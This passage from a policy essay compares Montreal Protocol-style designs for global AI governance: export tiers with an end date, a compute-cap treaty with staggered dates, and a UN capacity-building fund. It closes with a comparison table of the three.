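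Other writers prefer different models. *Look to the Skies*, an essay from November 2026, recommends civil aviation, where common safety rules helped the growth of an industry that already depended on crossing borders. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that some authors think a two-state treaty is more feasible at first than one open to all.

### Export tiers with an end date

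Export controls could copy the Protocol's fixed schedule. A government could publish the date on which each restricted country will get the same terms as allies, with allowances that rise in steps until then. Governments and companies would at least know what to expect, which they did not under the Diffusion Framework or its successor.

The steps could also depend on conduct, so that a country kept its place on the schedule if it stopped diversion and fell behind if it did not. The Multilateral Fund's yearly instalments worked in a similar way. But the United States, as the supplier, would judge each country's conduct and would gain from judging it strictly. In the ozone regime, the Implementation Committee examined the cases. The schedule would be only a statement of intentions unless the United States accepted a similar committee, and nothing in recent US rules suggests that it would.

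### A treaty with later dates for some countries

A treaty against dangerous AI would be closer to the Protocol in form, because every member would accept the same final limit. Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* is an early draft of such a treaty. Its main provision bans developing AI systems that use more than a set amount of computing power.

Later dates for developing countries would suit such a ban poorly. Damage to the ozone layer added up tonne by tonne, so the world could tolerate ten more years of CFC use by countries that accounted for 12 per cent of it. If the fear is that one very capable system could escape control or help someone make a weapon, a single training run in a country with a later date could do the damage. Developers would also have a reason to rent data centres there. China makes this problem worse, since it is an Article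 5 party under the Protocol and has some of the strongest AI developers outside the United States. Washington would not accept a delay for China, and a delay that left China out would need a new definition of "developing country", which the ozone parties never agreed on.

Hydrobromofluorocarbons are a better precedent from the Protocol. Every country had to give them up on the same date because hardly anyone used them. Most countries have no company that trains frontier models, so a common date would have little immediate effect on them. But they would lose the chance to build such companies later, while the countries that already lead would keep what they had. Argentina's 1987 complaint about a single global limit would apply here too.

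A compute treaty could still give developing countries later dates for administrative duties, such as registering data centres or training inspectors, while the ban itself applied to everyone from the same day. Article 4B of the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries extra years to set up licensing for some chemicals, because a small customs service needs time to learn a new system.

### A fund that pays for access

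A UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI in September 2024. *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, proposed starting with $1 billion to $3 billion. The report sorts countries into five tiers, from those without reliable electricity or a national AI strategy to those that develop their own large models. These tiers are based on what each country lacks, whereas the American tiers grouped countries by how far Washington trusted them. The report also describes what each country would need to do to move up.

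The fund would try to move a group of the poorest countries from the lowest tier to the next in two to four years, and it could close once it had met its goals. It could release money as countries reached agreed targets, a method the report takes from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. The report does not use the Multilateral Fund as a model, although that fund also pays by results.

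The AI fund would differ greatly from the Multilateral Fund. Industrial countries pay into the ozone fund according to a fixed scale, while contributions to the AI fund would be voluntary. One idea in the report is for technology companies to donate 0.01 to 0.05 per cent of the value of certain transactions. At the lower rate, raising $1 billion a year would require $10 trillion in transactions. Recipients would also promise nothing comparable to ending CFC use, so donors would be paying for development rather than compliance. Guterres responds that such spending is an investment, because countries that can use AI become new markets.

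Even the larger budget would buy little computing. If the 92 vulnerable countries in the UN report shared $3 billion equally, each would get about $33 million, enough for some 1,100 H100s at $30,000 each if it spent nothing on training, data or electricity. A single buyer could have ordered more than that under the small-order exception in the 2025 American rule, so lack of money is a greater obstacle for these countries than export controls.

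Progress on a global AI fund has been slow compared with the Multilateral Fund, which started work about seven months after the parties agreed to create it. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion AI fund, an amount he described as less than 1 per cent of one technology company's annual revenue (News, *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations*, 2026). By September, dpa-AFX was still describing the fund as something he had called for.

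Governments also disagree about who should shape such help. In November 2026 a UN committee voted 79 to 57, with more than 40 abstentions, to approve a Russian draft resolution that called for wider access for developing countries and warned against a monopoly by a few companies and states. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that Canada called its objections mainly procedural and that the European Union thought the draft prejudged a separate UN process. The vote is therefore poor evidence of how many governments oppose sharing access. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poor countries to take part in the next round of UN talks. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports that China launched its own World AI Cooperation Organization in July with 29 signatory countries.

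### Which design comes closest

| | Export tiers with an end date | Treaty with later dates for some | Fund that pays for access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must keep the promise | The supplier | Every member | The donors |
| Substitutes | Help buyers avoid the limits | Safer systems, not yet proven | Not needed |
| Money | None | Could be added | The whole purpose, but voluntary |
| Trade leverage | Held by one government | Strong if the United States and China join | None |
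| Automatic end date | The supplier can change it | Possible, but a fixed limit weakens | Possible for the fund itself |
| Shared harm | Rivalry is the reason for the limits | Accepted by many, but not by the leaders | Not needed |

The treaty resembles the ozone case most, especially if it came with a fund. Countries would give something up for a common purpose and could be paid for it, as in the bargain struck in London in 1990. The best-known part of that bargain, later deadlines for developing countries, carries over worst. Payment for accepting a limit carries over better, though developing countries would probably want access to the most useful AI systems in exchange for leaving frontier development to others, and the companies that own those systems would have to agree to supply them.
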